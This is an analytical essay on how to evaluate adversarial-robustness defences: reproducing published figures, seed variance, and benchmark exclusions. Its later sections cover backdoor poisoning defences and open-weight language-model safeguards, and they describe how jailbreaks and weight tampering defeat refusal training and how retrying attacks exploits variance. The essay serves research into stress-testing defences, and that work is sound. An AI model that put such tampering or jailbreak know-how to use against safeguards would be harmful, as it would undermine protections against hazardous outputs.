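Fixed weights let evaluators correct a figure repeatedly, because the model stays the same between measurements. AutoAttack runs its one gradient-free attack after its gradient attacks and issues a warning if that attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points, since this often means that the model hides its gradients. In 2021, it issued this warning for a model from Xiao and colleagues, who had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then repeated the gradient-free attack from 30 random starting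 points and got 7.40%.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model (the surrogate) and uses them against another. It uses 71 defended CIFAR-10 models and 21 defended ImageNet models from RobustBench. Three models per dataset served as surrogates, and a few did not work with all nine attacks, which left 66 CIFAR-10 models and 17 ImageNet models as targets. RobustBench's large collection made this possible, since few research groups could train that many robust models for a single experiment.

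Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks on defended targets worked better with defended surrogates than with undefended ones, by about 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Earlier tests of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates, so they underestimated the danger. The result is mainly about adversarially trained models. Fenaux and colleagues describe their defended models as covering the main categories of defence, including detectors and input cleaning, but this is doubtful because RobustBench ranks classifiers that label every input, which excludes detectors that reject some inputs.

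Relying on released models also encourages researchers to test new attacks on the same few targets. Croce and colleagues observe that many attack papers use only two well-known models per dataset, one from Madry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES. On the CIFAR-10 model from Madry and colleagues, the two best attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points in 2021. A lead that small may only reflect adaptation to that model's weights. The larger library was partly a response to this problem.

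### Defences that the collections leave out

RobustBench accepts only models that AutoAttack can test reliably. The organisers exclude classifiers that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop on every input. Zero gradients give gradient attacks no information. Randomness makes the gradients noisy and can change the prediction from one run to the next, so robust accuracy needs a new definition. Optimisation loops greatly increase the computation needed for gradients.

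These rules would have worked well on the nine defences from 2018. They would have excluded thermometer encoding for its zero gradients, three other defences for their randomness, and PixelDefend and Defense-GAN for searching for a cleaner image at test time. The LID detector does not fit a leaderboard of classifiers. The remaining two defences, both forms of adversarial training, are the ones that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

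But the rules also exclude defences with merit, such as randomised smoothing. Region-based classification breaks two of the rules, because its vote is random and has no usable gradient, so it cannot appear on the leaderboard however well someone builds it. The evidence about it still comes from separate experiments, such as those of Cao and of He and colleagues. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded models. They preferred a narrow benchmark to one that drastically overestimates some defences, which is reasonable for a leaderboard. However, readers may take a defence's absence from RobustBench as evidence against it.

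A standard attack may not be enough, even for defences that AutoAttack can test. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It succeeded only partially on two of them, but Tramèr and colleagues broke both completely with their own attacks.

Inventors also influence what outsiders test. If evaluators use only the datasets where inventors claimed robustness, a team that claims it only on MNIST will face tests only on MNIST. A team that releases no weights can blame any successful attack on how the attacker trained the model. Both choices can be honest, since training on ImageNet is expensive and old files get lost. But cautious or careless inventors still face fewer tests than those who make ambitious claims and publish everything.

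### When a released model differs from the defence

A released model may be the best of several that its inventors trained. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a normal distribution, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. With the standard deviation of 0.39 points found for TRADES on a WideResNet-28-10, choosing the best run raises the reported accuracy by about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 points respectively. The gains from five and ten runs are at least as large as the typical gap between neighbouring entries near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

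How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An attacker faces a slightly harder target than usual, so a successful attack is more convincing. Someone who plans to use the released weights gets the benefit of the selection. But a hospital that trains its own version should expect a result slightly below the published figure, even if it copies the training recipe exactly.

Inventors can also make mistakes that weaken their own model. One of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study, from Hu and colleagues, counts how many steps a gradient attack needs to change an image's label, and rejects the image if it needs too many. The attack built into the detector left out a standard operation, which keeps only the sign of each gradient value so that all steps are the same size. The inventors said they had intended this. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably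 have worked better with the standard version. They reduced the released defence to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without ever triggering the detector, but left the corrected version as an exercise for readers.

For this reason, they do not claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless. They even found some evidence that the idea behind ME-Net helps. When they removed its reconstruction step and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get the accuracy below 10% at ε = 8/255, although the classifier had never been trained on adversarial examples. An ordinary classifier's accuracy usually falls to zero. Training on damaged and reconstructed images may therefore give a little robustness, though the full defence is far less robust than originally claimed.

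Released code can also differ from the code behind the paper. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) describes a dispute over SABRE, a defence that cleans each input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. SABRE was published at a leading security conference with the claim that it was three times as robust as the previous best defence. Its inventors released four versions of the code, and Carlini broke each one with a very small change.

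| Version of SABRE | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Removed a wrapper that hid the true gradient | 0% |
| New rounding step | Ignored the rounding when computing gradients | 0% |
| Different rounding step | Switched the rounding off while making adversarial examples | 0% |
| No rounding | Reversed the direction of the attack's steps | 4% |

The second version shows why the weights matter. The inventors had no trained CIFAR-10 model to offer, so Carlini trained one with their published code. After the attack succeeded, they replied that the defence needed a different adjustment for CIFAR-10, which an outsider could not quickly check. In late May 2024, the inventors released new code with a trained model. Carlini reduced that model's accuracy to 0% the same day, and since the inventors had supplied the model, Carlini's training could not explain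 the result.

It was still unclear whether anyone had attacked the version of SABRE tested in the original paper. According to Carlini, the inventors first said that rounding was necessary to SABRE and that they had accidentally left it out of the code, but later said that the version without rounding matched their original experiments. The paper reported 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard gradient attack. When Carlini ran the inventors' evaluation on the fourth version, accuracy under that attack was 100%, so this version could not have produced the published result either.

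This is one side of a dispute that took place partly in private messages. But anyone can rerun the published code, and four failures in a row are strong evidence against SABRE as released. They don't prove that the model behind the published figures was equally weak, because nobody outside the team seems to have had it. Releasing the exact model evaluated in the paper, as the guidelines request, would have prevented most of this argument.

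### How few defences still run

The largest obstacle to testing only released models is that few are usable. To build AutoAdvExBench, a test of whether AI systems can break defences unaided, Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 research papers from the previous ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. The team then narrowed these by hand to the 211 with public code. The code would run for only 46 of them, which came from 40 repositories.

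Those 46 papers are 22% of the 211 selected, a success rate that might rise with more work on each paper. They are less than 3% of the 1,652, but that figure is less fair because the automatic filters let through many papers that do not propose a defence, and the team deliberately dropped most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training.

Running the code is also easier than obtaining the inventors' weights. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack on one of their 51 implementations (some papers had more than one) is not conclusive evidence against the defence, because they may have chosen poor settings or simplified the method. An evaluator who needs a firm answer about one of these defences may still have to train it carefully, even on its original dataset.

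## Retraining with checks when no defended model exists

An evaluator who trains a defended model needs a way to notice mistakes. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to compare many defences on equal terms, had few such checks, and its errors help show what the checks should cover. The researchers reimplemented many published attacks and defences in one software framework and tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained ordinary classifiers, ran every attack on them and saved the adversarial examples. Then they trained a defended model for each defence and measured how many of the saved examples still fooled it.

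### A ranking that came out backwards

In Ling and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an early, simple form of adversarial training had the best average score. Madry and colleagues' procedure scored lower, although earlier work had found it clearly stronger. Carlini compared the DEEPSEC version of that procedure with the original in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019) and found three differences.

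| | Madry and colleagues | DEEPSEC |
|---|---|---|
| Images used in training | Adversarial only | Adversarial and ordinary |
| Network | Large | Small |
| Passes through the data | 83 | 20 |

The mixture of images is an implementation mistake, and the other two differences are poor choices of network and settings. All three would tend to weaken the model. Carlini says only that they "possibly" explain the ranking, and this caution is justified, because the attacks could have produced a wrong ranking even if the models had been trained perfectly. Ling and colleagues made their adversarial examples on undefended classifiers, then tested whether those examples also fooled a defended model. A model can do well on this test and still fail under a direct attack. Ling and colleagues also averaged over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks and used ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, whereas Madry and colleagues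 claimed robustness only under ℓ∞ and only up to about 0.03.

The attacks were also weak. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC's version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded 30.4% of the time, compared with 66% for Carlini's version on the same model. JSMA's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when Carlini switched to a standard public implementation.

Carlini also ran the DEEPSEC fast gradient sign attack 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and Ling and colleagues had reported no error bars. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of $6.8\times\sqrt2\approx9.6$ points, so two attacks would have to differ by about 19 points before anyone could be confident that one was better. Carlini does not say what changed between runs. Drawing a new sample of 1,000 images each time would produce a standard deviation of only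 about 1.5 points, so something else must have varied, perhaps the trained network. The 16 runs also help distinguish the effect of the bug from noise. The published 30.4% is typical for this code, but 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average, so chance can't explain the gap.

Another error came from the choice of images. Ling and colleagues tested each defended model only on examples that had fooled the ordinary classifier. LLC, a single-step attack, fooled the ordinary classifier on 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those examples also fooled the adversarially trained model. ILLC, the iterative version, fooled the ordinary classifier on all 1,000, and 16.3% of those examples also fooled the adversarially trained model. ILLC therefore fooled the defended model 163 times and LLC about 52 times, although the percentages make LLC look more than twice as effective.

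The complaint about transferred examples also led to a public exchange on DEEPSEC's code page, under Carlini's *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). DEEPSEC's maintainer replied that the paper had stated near the beginning that it assumed an attacker who knows the ordinary classifier fully but is unaware of any defence. The maintainer added that the results of adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best one. The maintainer also said that users could attack most of the defended models directly by swapping the model file.

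The point about skill is correct, and it is why measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. But even a mediocre direct attack usually gives a tighter bound than borrowed examples do, and Ling and colleagues could have run one with little effort if it took only a change of file. Carlini answered that the assumption belonged in the abstract and conclusions too, since a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against white-box attackers. According to ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the *DEEPSEC* code was last changed in May 2019 and has 15 open issues. Anyone who uses the framework now should check its implementations first.

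### Reproduce the published result first

Carlini's main advice to people who rewrite a method is to compare the new version with an existing one. For a defence, this means training it on its original dataset and checking the result against the published figure before using the new data. Ling and colleagues could have compared their adversarial training with published results, which would probably have revealed the problem with the 20-pass model.

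The rebuilt thermometer-encoding model passed this check. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy under the inventors' attack, then cut it to 30% with their own. They also reproduced the 50% that the inventors had reported under the same attack for a model without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues' attack lowered that model's accuracy to 1% with half the permitted change, so the encoding alone added no measurable robustness.

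Matching two of the original paper's figures is much better than matching one, because errors can cancel. If a retrained copy is 5 points less robust than the original and the evaluator's attack is 5 points weaker, the evaluator will measure exactly the published number. The same two mistakes are less likely to cancel for clean accuracy, for a second attack or at a different ε as well. An evaluator should therefore reproduce as many of the paper's figures as possible.

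Reproduction must begin with the attack used in the original paper, even if it is a poor one, because the published figure depends on it. Matching that figure shows that the retrained model is a fair copy, but does not show that the figure was right. In the original thermometer encoding paper, for example, adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which was supposed to be stronger, left it at 80%. An attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it, so the direct attack was failing.

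The 30% result is also lower than the 47% achieved by adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded model was trained against the inventors' weak attack and so did not become robust to a strong one. Their result refutes the published method. A version trained on the stronger attack might do better, but it would be a new method and would need its own test.

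Reproducing the published result removes most implementation errors, at least in the code that the original dataset exercises. It helps much less with tuning, because settings that recover a published CIFAR-10 figure may be wrong for X-rays. For instance, someone who had reproduced N-FGSM's CIFAR-10 result exactly would have been more confident in using the same step size on PathMNIST, where it was unsuitable.

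### How close is close enough?

Sharma and colleagues built *Landseer* to find out whether defences still work when a developer combines several of them. They counted a reproduction as successful if its result was within 3% of the published value, which they describe as typical variation between runs. They do not say whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the published value. If the published robust accuracy is 60%, the first reading allows a difference of 3 points and the second allows 1.8.

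For adversarial training, 3 points would be too generous. Repeated runs of one recipe usually differ by less than a point, and a copy that fell 2.9 points short would pass even though something had almost certainly gone wrong. A tolerance based on the method's own variation is safer. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the published figure comes from one run and the evaluator averages $n$ new ones, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

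$$s\sqrt{1+\frac1n}.$$

If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.39 points, as found for TRADES, the difference between one published run and the mean of five new runs has a standard deviation of 0.43 points. A gap of more than about 0.9 points, roughly twice that, deserves investigation. The published run may have been the best of several, which would justify allowing a slightly larger gap when the new mean is lower.

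Sharma and colleagues also distinguish between reproducing a result with the original code and data and replicating it with different data or modified code. Several tools passed only one of these tests. A method for finding outliers in training data gave its published results on its own datasets but did not work on CIFAR-10. The researchers could not reproduce the published result for TRADES because its code depends on old graphics software, but they got the official code to work in their own setup and used it in their experiments. The version of TRADES in *Landseer* had therefore not passed the 3% test.

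*Landseer* tests TRADES on ResNet-20, a much smaller network than the one its inventors used. Carlini had criticised Ling and colleagues for the same kind of substitution. It matters less in *Landseer*, where the main question is how a defence's performance changes when another is added, but the robust accuracy of this small model is little evidence of how well TRADES works in general.

The 3% tolerance is also too wide for the way Sharma and colleagues classify those changes, which is to call a change of 2% to 5% moderate and anything larger severe. If runs vary by 3%, some of the moderate changes will be noise. The software can repeat each experiment with different seeds and combine the results, but the paper reports no spread, so readers cannot tell which changes would appear again if the experiments were repeated.

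### What the original optimisers confound

*Landseer* keeps the optimiser and learning-rate schedule from each defence's own paper. (The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.) This is the right choice for reproducing a published result, since a different optimiser would be one more possible cause of any gap. It is the wrong choice for comparing defences with each other. Let $R(D,o)$ be the robust accuracy of defence $D$ trained with optimiser $o$. If two defences come with different optimisers, the difference between their scores is

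$$R(D_1,o_1)-R(D_2,o_2)=\big[R(D_1,o_1)-R(D_2,o_1)\big]+\big[R(D_2,o_1)-R(D_2,o_2)\big].$$

The left bracket compares the defences under one optimiser, and the right bracket is the effect of changing the optimiser. An experiment that keeps the original settings measures only the sum of the two. The optimiser's effect can be large. Pang and colleagues saw a 6-point drop with AdamW, which would count as severe in *Landseer*.

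Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that if two defences use different optimisers and this harms either defence, they record the pair as interfering. A developer who reads that result might drop one of the defences when switching its optimiser would have been enough. Training each defence with both optimisers would separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the defences. This would take two extra runs per pair and some tuning of the learning rate, since a rate that suits one optimiser may be poor for another. Sharma and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

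### Hold the network fixed and list every other change

A network that differs from the original or the baseline can confound the results in the same way. Carlini and Wagner's test of dimensionality reduction, one of the ten methods in their 2017 study, shows how to control for this. Bhagoji and colleagues had proposed describing each image by only its first few principal components, so that an attacker has fewer directions in which to change it. The components do not preserve the layout of the pixels, which rules out a convolutional network. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the same simple, fully connected design as Bhagoji and colleagues on MNIST and varied only the number of components.

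Discarding components helped within that design. The best version kept 25 components, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the version that kept all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was both more accurate and harder to fool. The defence therefore isn't worth using on MNIST, because it forces a switch to a weaker kind of network and doesn't make up for the loss. Whenever a defence restricts the choice of network, an evaluator needs both baselines to tell whether the defence has an effect and whether it is worth using.

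Sometimes the network has to change because the original takes 32-pixel images and the new images are larger. The results can still match the published ones. Guo and colleagues tested input transformations such as cropping and JPEG compression on a ResNet-50 and reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for the best of them. Athalye and colleagues reproduced these results with a different network, InceptionV3, then reduced the accuracy to 0% with their attacks. It would be risky to assume that results will also match after a change of network for defences with more trained parts.

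Changes smaller than a new network are easy to forget, so an evaluator should write down every change to the original defence and show the list to its inventors. Mahmood and colleagues documented their changes and consulted the inventors when they re-implemented the Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies a random series of distortions to each image before classifying it. This kind of defence has many settings that depend on the dataset. A blur a few pixels wide hardly affects an ImageNet photograph but can remove most of the detail in a CIFAR-10 image, so a faithful copy of the code could still be a poor version of the defence on small images.

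A defence's inventors can spot a misreading of their method that no test would reveal, and they may remember settings that the paper left out. They can help less with tuning for a dataset they have never used. They also want the defence to do well, and if they hear about a bad result they may suggest changes until it improves, so it is better to ask them before running the attacks and to record their answers.

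### Tune, repeat and publish on the new dataset

Reproduction and consultation mostly happen before the new dataset is used, but tuning error can only be reduced on the new data itself. The evaluator should try the same number of settings for the defended model and its baseline, and choose between them by robust accuracy on images not used in the final test. This comparison is still imperfect when one method has more settings to tune, because the same number of trials covers less of its range. Publishing the score for every setting tried lets readers see whether it was still rising at the edge of the search.

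Once the settings are fixed, training with several seeds shows how much the result varies from run to run, but it doesn't reveal an error that all the runs share. The 16 runs of the DEEPSEC attack gave fairly consistent results, yet their average of 32.7% was about half of what a correct version achieved.

Clean accuracy is useful for rejecting bad models. When Sharma and colleagues adapted a library for privacy-protecting training to CIFAR-10, a plain convolutional network trained with it scored less than 50% and a residual one about 35%, so they left the library out of their experiments. That was sensible, though the low scores don't show whether the library or their adaptation was at fault. Good clean accuracy is much weaker evidence that a model was trained well, since a bad choice of weight decay can leave it almost unchanged.

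Finally, the evaluator should release the new weights, as Ling and colleagues did. Their repository includes the retrained defended models, the original classifiers and the adversarial examples. Carlini could therefore run a corrected attack on a DEEPSEC classifier and get 66% instead of 30.4%, with no dispute over who had trained it. If the settings and code are released too, someone else can find mistakes in the training and train a better model.

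### Moving one detector to chest X-rays

In a hypothetical case that combines these checks, an evaluator wants to know whether Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector would protect a chest X-ray classifier. The detector is a second copy of the classifier, trained to recover the right label from adversarial examples. It suits this example because its published results include an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate, the attack evaded the detector 57.2% of the time, or 99.8% when the detector had not trained on adversarial examples.

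1. **Fix the question.** Before training anything, the evaluator chooses an ε with a radiologist, small enough that no permitted change could alter the diagnosis. The false positive rate stays at 5%. The evaluator divides the X-rays by patient into four groups, for training, choosing settings, setting the threshold and final testing, so that two images of one person never fall into different groups.

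2. **Reproduce both CIFAR-10 figures.** The evaluator trains five detectors with adversarial examples and five without, using the original network and attack. The published 57.2% is an average of three runs, so its difference from an average of five has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1/3+1/5}\approx0.73s$. If single runs vary by 2 points, a gap of up to about 3 points is acceptable.

3. **Change the network but not the data.** X-rays need a network that accepts larger images. The evaluator trains that network and its detector on enlarged CIFAR-10 images first. Without this step, a poor result on X-rays could come from either the network or the data. The enlarged images also have more pixels, so the evaluator keeps the limit in ℓ∞, which doesn't depend on their number.

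4. **Train and tune on X-rays.** The base classifier's clean accuracy should be close to the best published for the dataset. The evaluator then tries twenty combinations of learning rate, training length and training attack for the detector. A simple rival, which looks only at how confident the classifier is, gets the same adversarial examples and also twenty trials.

5. **Repeat the best settings.** Five new seeds, with the base classifier retrained each time, show the variation that a hospital would face. The test group needs plenty of ordinary images. With 1,000 of them, a true false positive rate of 5% produces about 50 false alarms, give or take 7. With 10,000 the rate is accurate to about 0.2 points.

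6. **Attack in stages.** The evaluator starts with an oblivious attack, continues with the published adaptive attack, and then gives that attack more steps and several starting points. With no limit on the changes, it should evade the detector on every image. If it doesn't, the attack needs fixing before anyone reports a result.

7. **Release everything.** This includes the weights of both networks, the threshold, the scores at all twenty settings and the list of changes.

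The conclusion depends on where the detector fails, if it fails at all.

| Outcome | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The CIFAR-10 figures do not come back | No conclusion about X-rays. The evaluator looks for a bug and asks the inventors. |
| They come back with the original network but not with the larger one | The detector depends on the network or on settings that suit it. The evaluator retunes on CIFAR-10 before going further. |
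| Both CIFAR-10 checks pass, but on X-rays the detector misses oblivious attacks at all twenty settings | This recipe, with this search, fails on this dataset. Other settings might still work. |
| It catches oblivious attacks, but the adaptive attack nearly always evades it | These detectors do not protect the X-ray classifier from an informed attacker. Bad training is an unlikely excuse, because the detectors work until the attacker takes them into account. |
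| The adaptive attack succeeds clearly less often than against the simple rival | The detector helps on these X-rays against the attacks tried so far. A better attack could reduce the benefit. |
| The five runs differ widely | The evaluator reports the range. A hospital that trains only once cannot rely on the average. |

A failure at all twenty settings is the hardest outcome to interpret, but one more experiment can narrow down the cause. Medical datasets are often small. If the X-ray detector had only 3,000 training images, the evaluator can train the CIFAR-10 version on 3,000 images too. If the CIFAR-10 detector then fails, the likely cause is the shortage of data, and a hospital with a larger archive might get a better result. If it still works, the cause is something about X-rays or the settings. The evaluator can then look for a specific explanation, as Carlini and Wagner did when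 they traced a detector's success on MNIST to the blank border around the digits.

The protocol takes at least 40 detector trainings: ten to reproduce the published figures, five for the change of network, twenty for the search and five for the final seeds. An evaluator who can run only half that many should use fewer seeds. Two runs are enough to reveal wild variation, but skipping the reproduction or the search would again leave it unclear whether the detector or its training caused a poor result.

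## Backdoor defences and language-model safeguards

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually by altering some of its training data. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in one corner. To test a backdoor defence, an evaluator normally trains a compromised model and then applies the defence to it, which takes a second round of training. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that set off the hidden behaviour.

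Mistakes in the two trainings can distort the result in opposite directions. If the evaluator applies the defence badly, the backdoor survives and the defence looks weak. If the model never learned the backdoor, a defence that removes backdoors looks excellent, because the trigger does nothing afterwards. A defence that detects compromised models then looks poor, because there is no backdoor to find. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) met this problem on MNIST, where two of their five attacks had little success, so they did not count those missed backdoors against the detectors.

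Some defences change the training process, so planting the backdoor and defending against it happen in a single run. The evaluator must also train a model on the same altered data without the defence, to check that the backdoor would have worked.

### Backdoor defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. In their conclusion, the reviewers write that 73% were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which seems inconsistent with their finding that most papers used three datasets. Most papers tested one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet, and about 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence.

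The reviewers then ran 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four network architectures and five attacks. They used the official code with its default settings throughout. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

Results changed drastically between datasets, and were sometimes better on the harder one. The defence NAD kept about 68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 when there was no attack, but severely damaged the classifiers on ImageNet. Metasift left only 12.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, also with no attack, but on ImageNet it kept roughly 66% to 80% and held the attack success rate to 1% or less. A method that works on ImageNet should also work on CIFAR-100, so Metasift's poor CIFAR-100 result is more likely due to its default settings than to its mechanism.

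Abad and colleagues concede that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are, but they consider it the only fair and realistic choice. It is realistic for a user who downloads the code and runs it, but it does not ensure that the defences are equally well tuned.

To measure how well the defaults carry over, they took each defence's attack success rate on the three datasets and calculated how far the rates lie from their mean. For one experiment with rates $a_1,a_2,a_3$ and mean $\mu$, the score is

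$$\frac{|a_1-\mu|+|a_2-\mu|+|a_3-\mu|}{3},$$

which they then averaged over all experiments. Rates of 10%, 40% and 70% give a score of 20, and a perfectly consistent defence scores 0. Three defences came close to 0. But two of them had destroyed the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, and the third, PDB, failed there completely. The score can also penalise a defence for something it didn't cause, because an attack that works on one dataset and fails on another produces inconsistent rates even if the defence does nothing.

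Repeated runs varied too. The reviewers ran each defence ten times in one setting, CIFAR-100 with a simple attack that altered 0.5% of the training data. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated considerably for more than half. For a defence applied after training, an evaluator can separate the two sources of variation by training $k$ compromised models and running the defence $m$ times on each. The average attack success rate then has variance

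$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{km},$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the spread between compromised models and $\sigma_D$ the spread between runs of the defence. Running the defence a hundred times on one compromised model leaves the first term as large as ever.

Defences that judge whether a whole model contains a backdoor take even more computation to test, because each trained model provides only one data point. Abad and colleagues trained ten poisoned models for this experiment, so a measured detection rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

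Their recommendations include publishing code, testing on varied datasets and architectures, repeating runs, and reporting how a defence affects a model that has no backdoor. They also advise either comparing all defences at their default settings or giving each the same tuning effort. The second option is safer because the inventors of a new defence have usually already tuned its defaults.

Even running many defences in one framework is difficult. Sharma and colleagues, whose survey covered data poisoning, privacy and other risks, began with 35 defences and brought 11 into their framework. Some methods can reproduce their published results without producing anything the next stage of a system can use.

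### The base model in place of the dataset

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, which builds a safeguard into the weights. An attacker may try to get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model comply. Jailbreaks are the closest counterpart of adversarial examples. If the developer has published the weights, an attacker can also tamper with the model itself.

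A trained-in safeguard starts from a base model $M$, so the defended model is $D(M,h,s)$, with $M$ replacing the dataset $S$. Researchers typically release defended weights for only one or two base models. To test whether a safeguard works on a newer model, an evaluator has to retrain the safeguard on it, using settings chosen for an older model.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) present TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model's parameters so that the tampering fails. They applied it to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct using eight large graphics processors. They gave tamper resistance a weight of 4 in the version that restricts hazardous biology and 3 in the one for chemistry. In the biology version, raising this weight from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy on hazardous questions after tampering from 39.9%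 to 35.2%, where guessing gives 25%, but also lowered general-knowledge accuracy from 62.5% to 54.7%. Nobody knows which weight would suit another base model. For chemistry, the training text about hazardous material is also private, which is a sensible precaution but prevents outsiders from repeating the training exactly on any model.

The base model matters even when the safety training is identical. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 collections of pretraining data and, for each, three base models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave all 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing the order of the examples, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how closely the compliance rates agreed across prompts.

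| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training on one base model gives nearly the same weaknesses, but pretraining the base model again on the same data changes them noticeably. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the pretraining data. An evaluator who wants the same base model needs the original weights, because reusing the pretraining seed isn't enough. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its own seed on different hardware, the copy was barely more similar to the original than a model trained from a new seed was.

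Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the particular base model for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares don't measure variation in which prompts the models failed on. The effect of example order is large enough to make a single safety-training run an unreliable basis for comparing two safeguards. These models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and the proportions could differ in much larger ones.

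### Released safeguards, tested again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, avoided the problem of retraining the safeguards TAR and RepNoise by using the developers' own weights. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into something like random noise. The researchers repeated the developers' tampering tests with the original software, running each test five times with different seeds.

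The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the inventors had reported their results accurately, but the worst new runs were far worse. At two of the three settings tested for RepNoise, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model. In all three TAR tests, the highest accuracy on hazardous-biology questions exceeded 60%, close to the original model's. The original RepNoise test involved no randomness, so repeating it unchanged would have given the same favourable result every time.

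The defended weights stay fixed, so only the attack varies between runs, and an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. If tampering succeeds in 30% of runs, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds $1-0.7^5\approx83\%$ of the time. The defence's worst run is therefore a better guide to security than the average over seeds, which describes a typical attempt.

The results also depended on evaluation details and on which release was tested. Tampering succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' custom training software with a widely used package. On an earlier release of TAR, changing the question format and reading the model's full answers raised accuracy on the hazardous-biology test from near chance to above 45%, without any tampering. The next release no longer had this weakness but was overcautious about harmless biology questions.

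Averaging test results can also hide a safeguard's failures. TAR's inventors averaged 28 tampering tests, most of them variations on one method. Two tests largely defeated the safeguard but had little effect on the average, even though an attacker would naturally choose them. Qi and colleagues do not conclude that either approach is hopeless, and they accept that later versions might improve.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which compares RepNoise with a newer method, BECON, supports the earlier finding that RepNoise is unstable. RepNoise had done better in two tampering tests with a single seed, and the paper repeated those two tests with three seeds. Lower scores mean less harmful output.

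| Test and method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| First test, BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Second test, RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Second test, BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise beats BECON in both tests on the first seed and loses to it in both on the other two. RepNoise's standard deviations are 14.8 and 20.1, whereas repeated runs of adversarial training on images usually differed by less than a point. With only three seeds, even BECON's lead of almost 7 points in the first test could be chance, and the second test is a tie. The check covered only the tests that BECON had lost, so it would have missed a lucky win for BECON elsewhere.

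### One safeguard, released and retrained

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first tested five safeguards using weights released by the inventors, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then re-implemented seven safeguards and trained each on three base models (Llama-3-8B, its Instruct version and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B), using the default settings from the original papers. Their main measure runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model gives more useful answers to harmful requests.

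Two safeguards, CRL and TAR, were tested both with their inventors' weights and after retraining. With the inventors' weights, CRL averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering, the same as the undefended model. The retrained CRL scored within 0.04 of the undefended model, both on the same base model and on Qwen3-8B. Bad retraining is therefore unlikely to explain CRL's failure.

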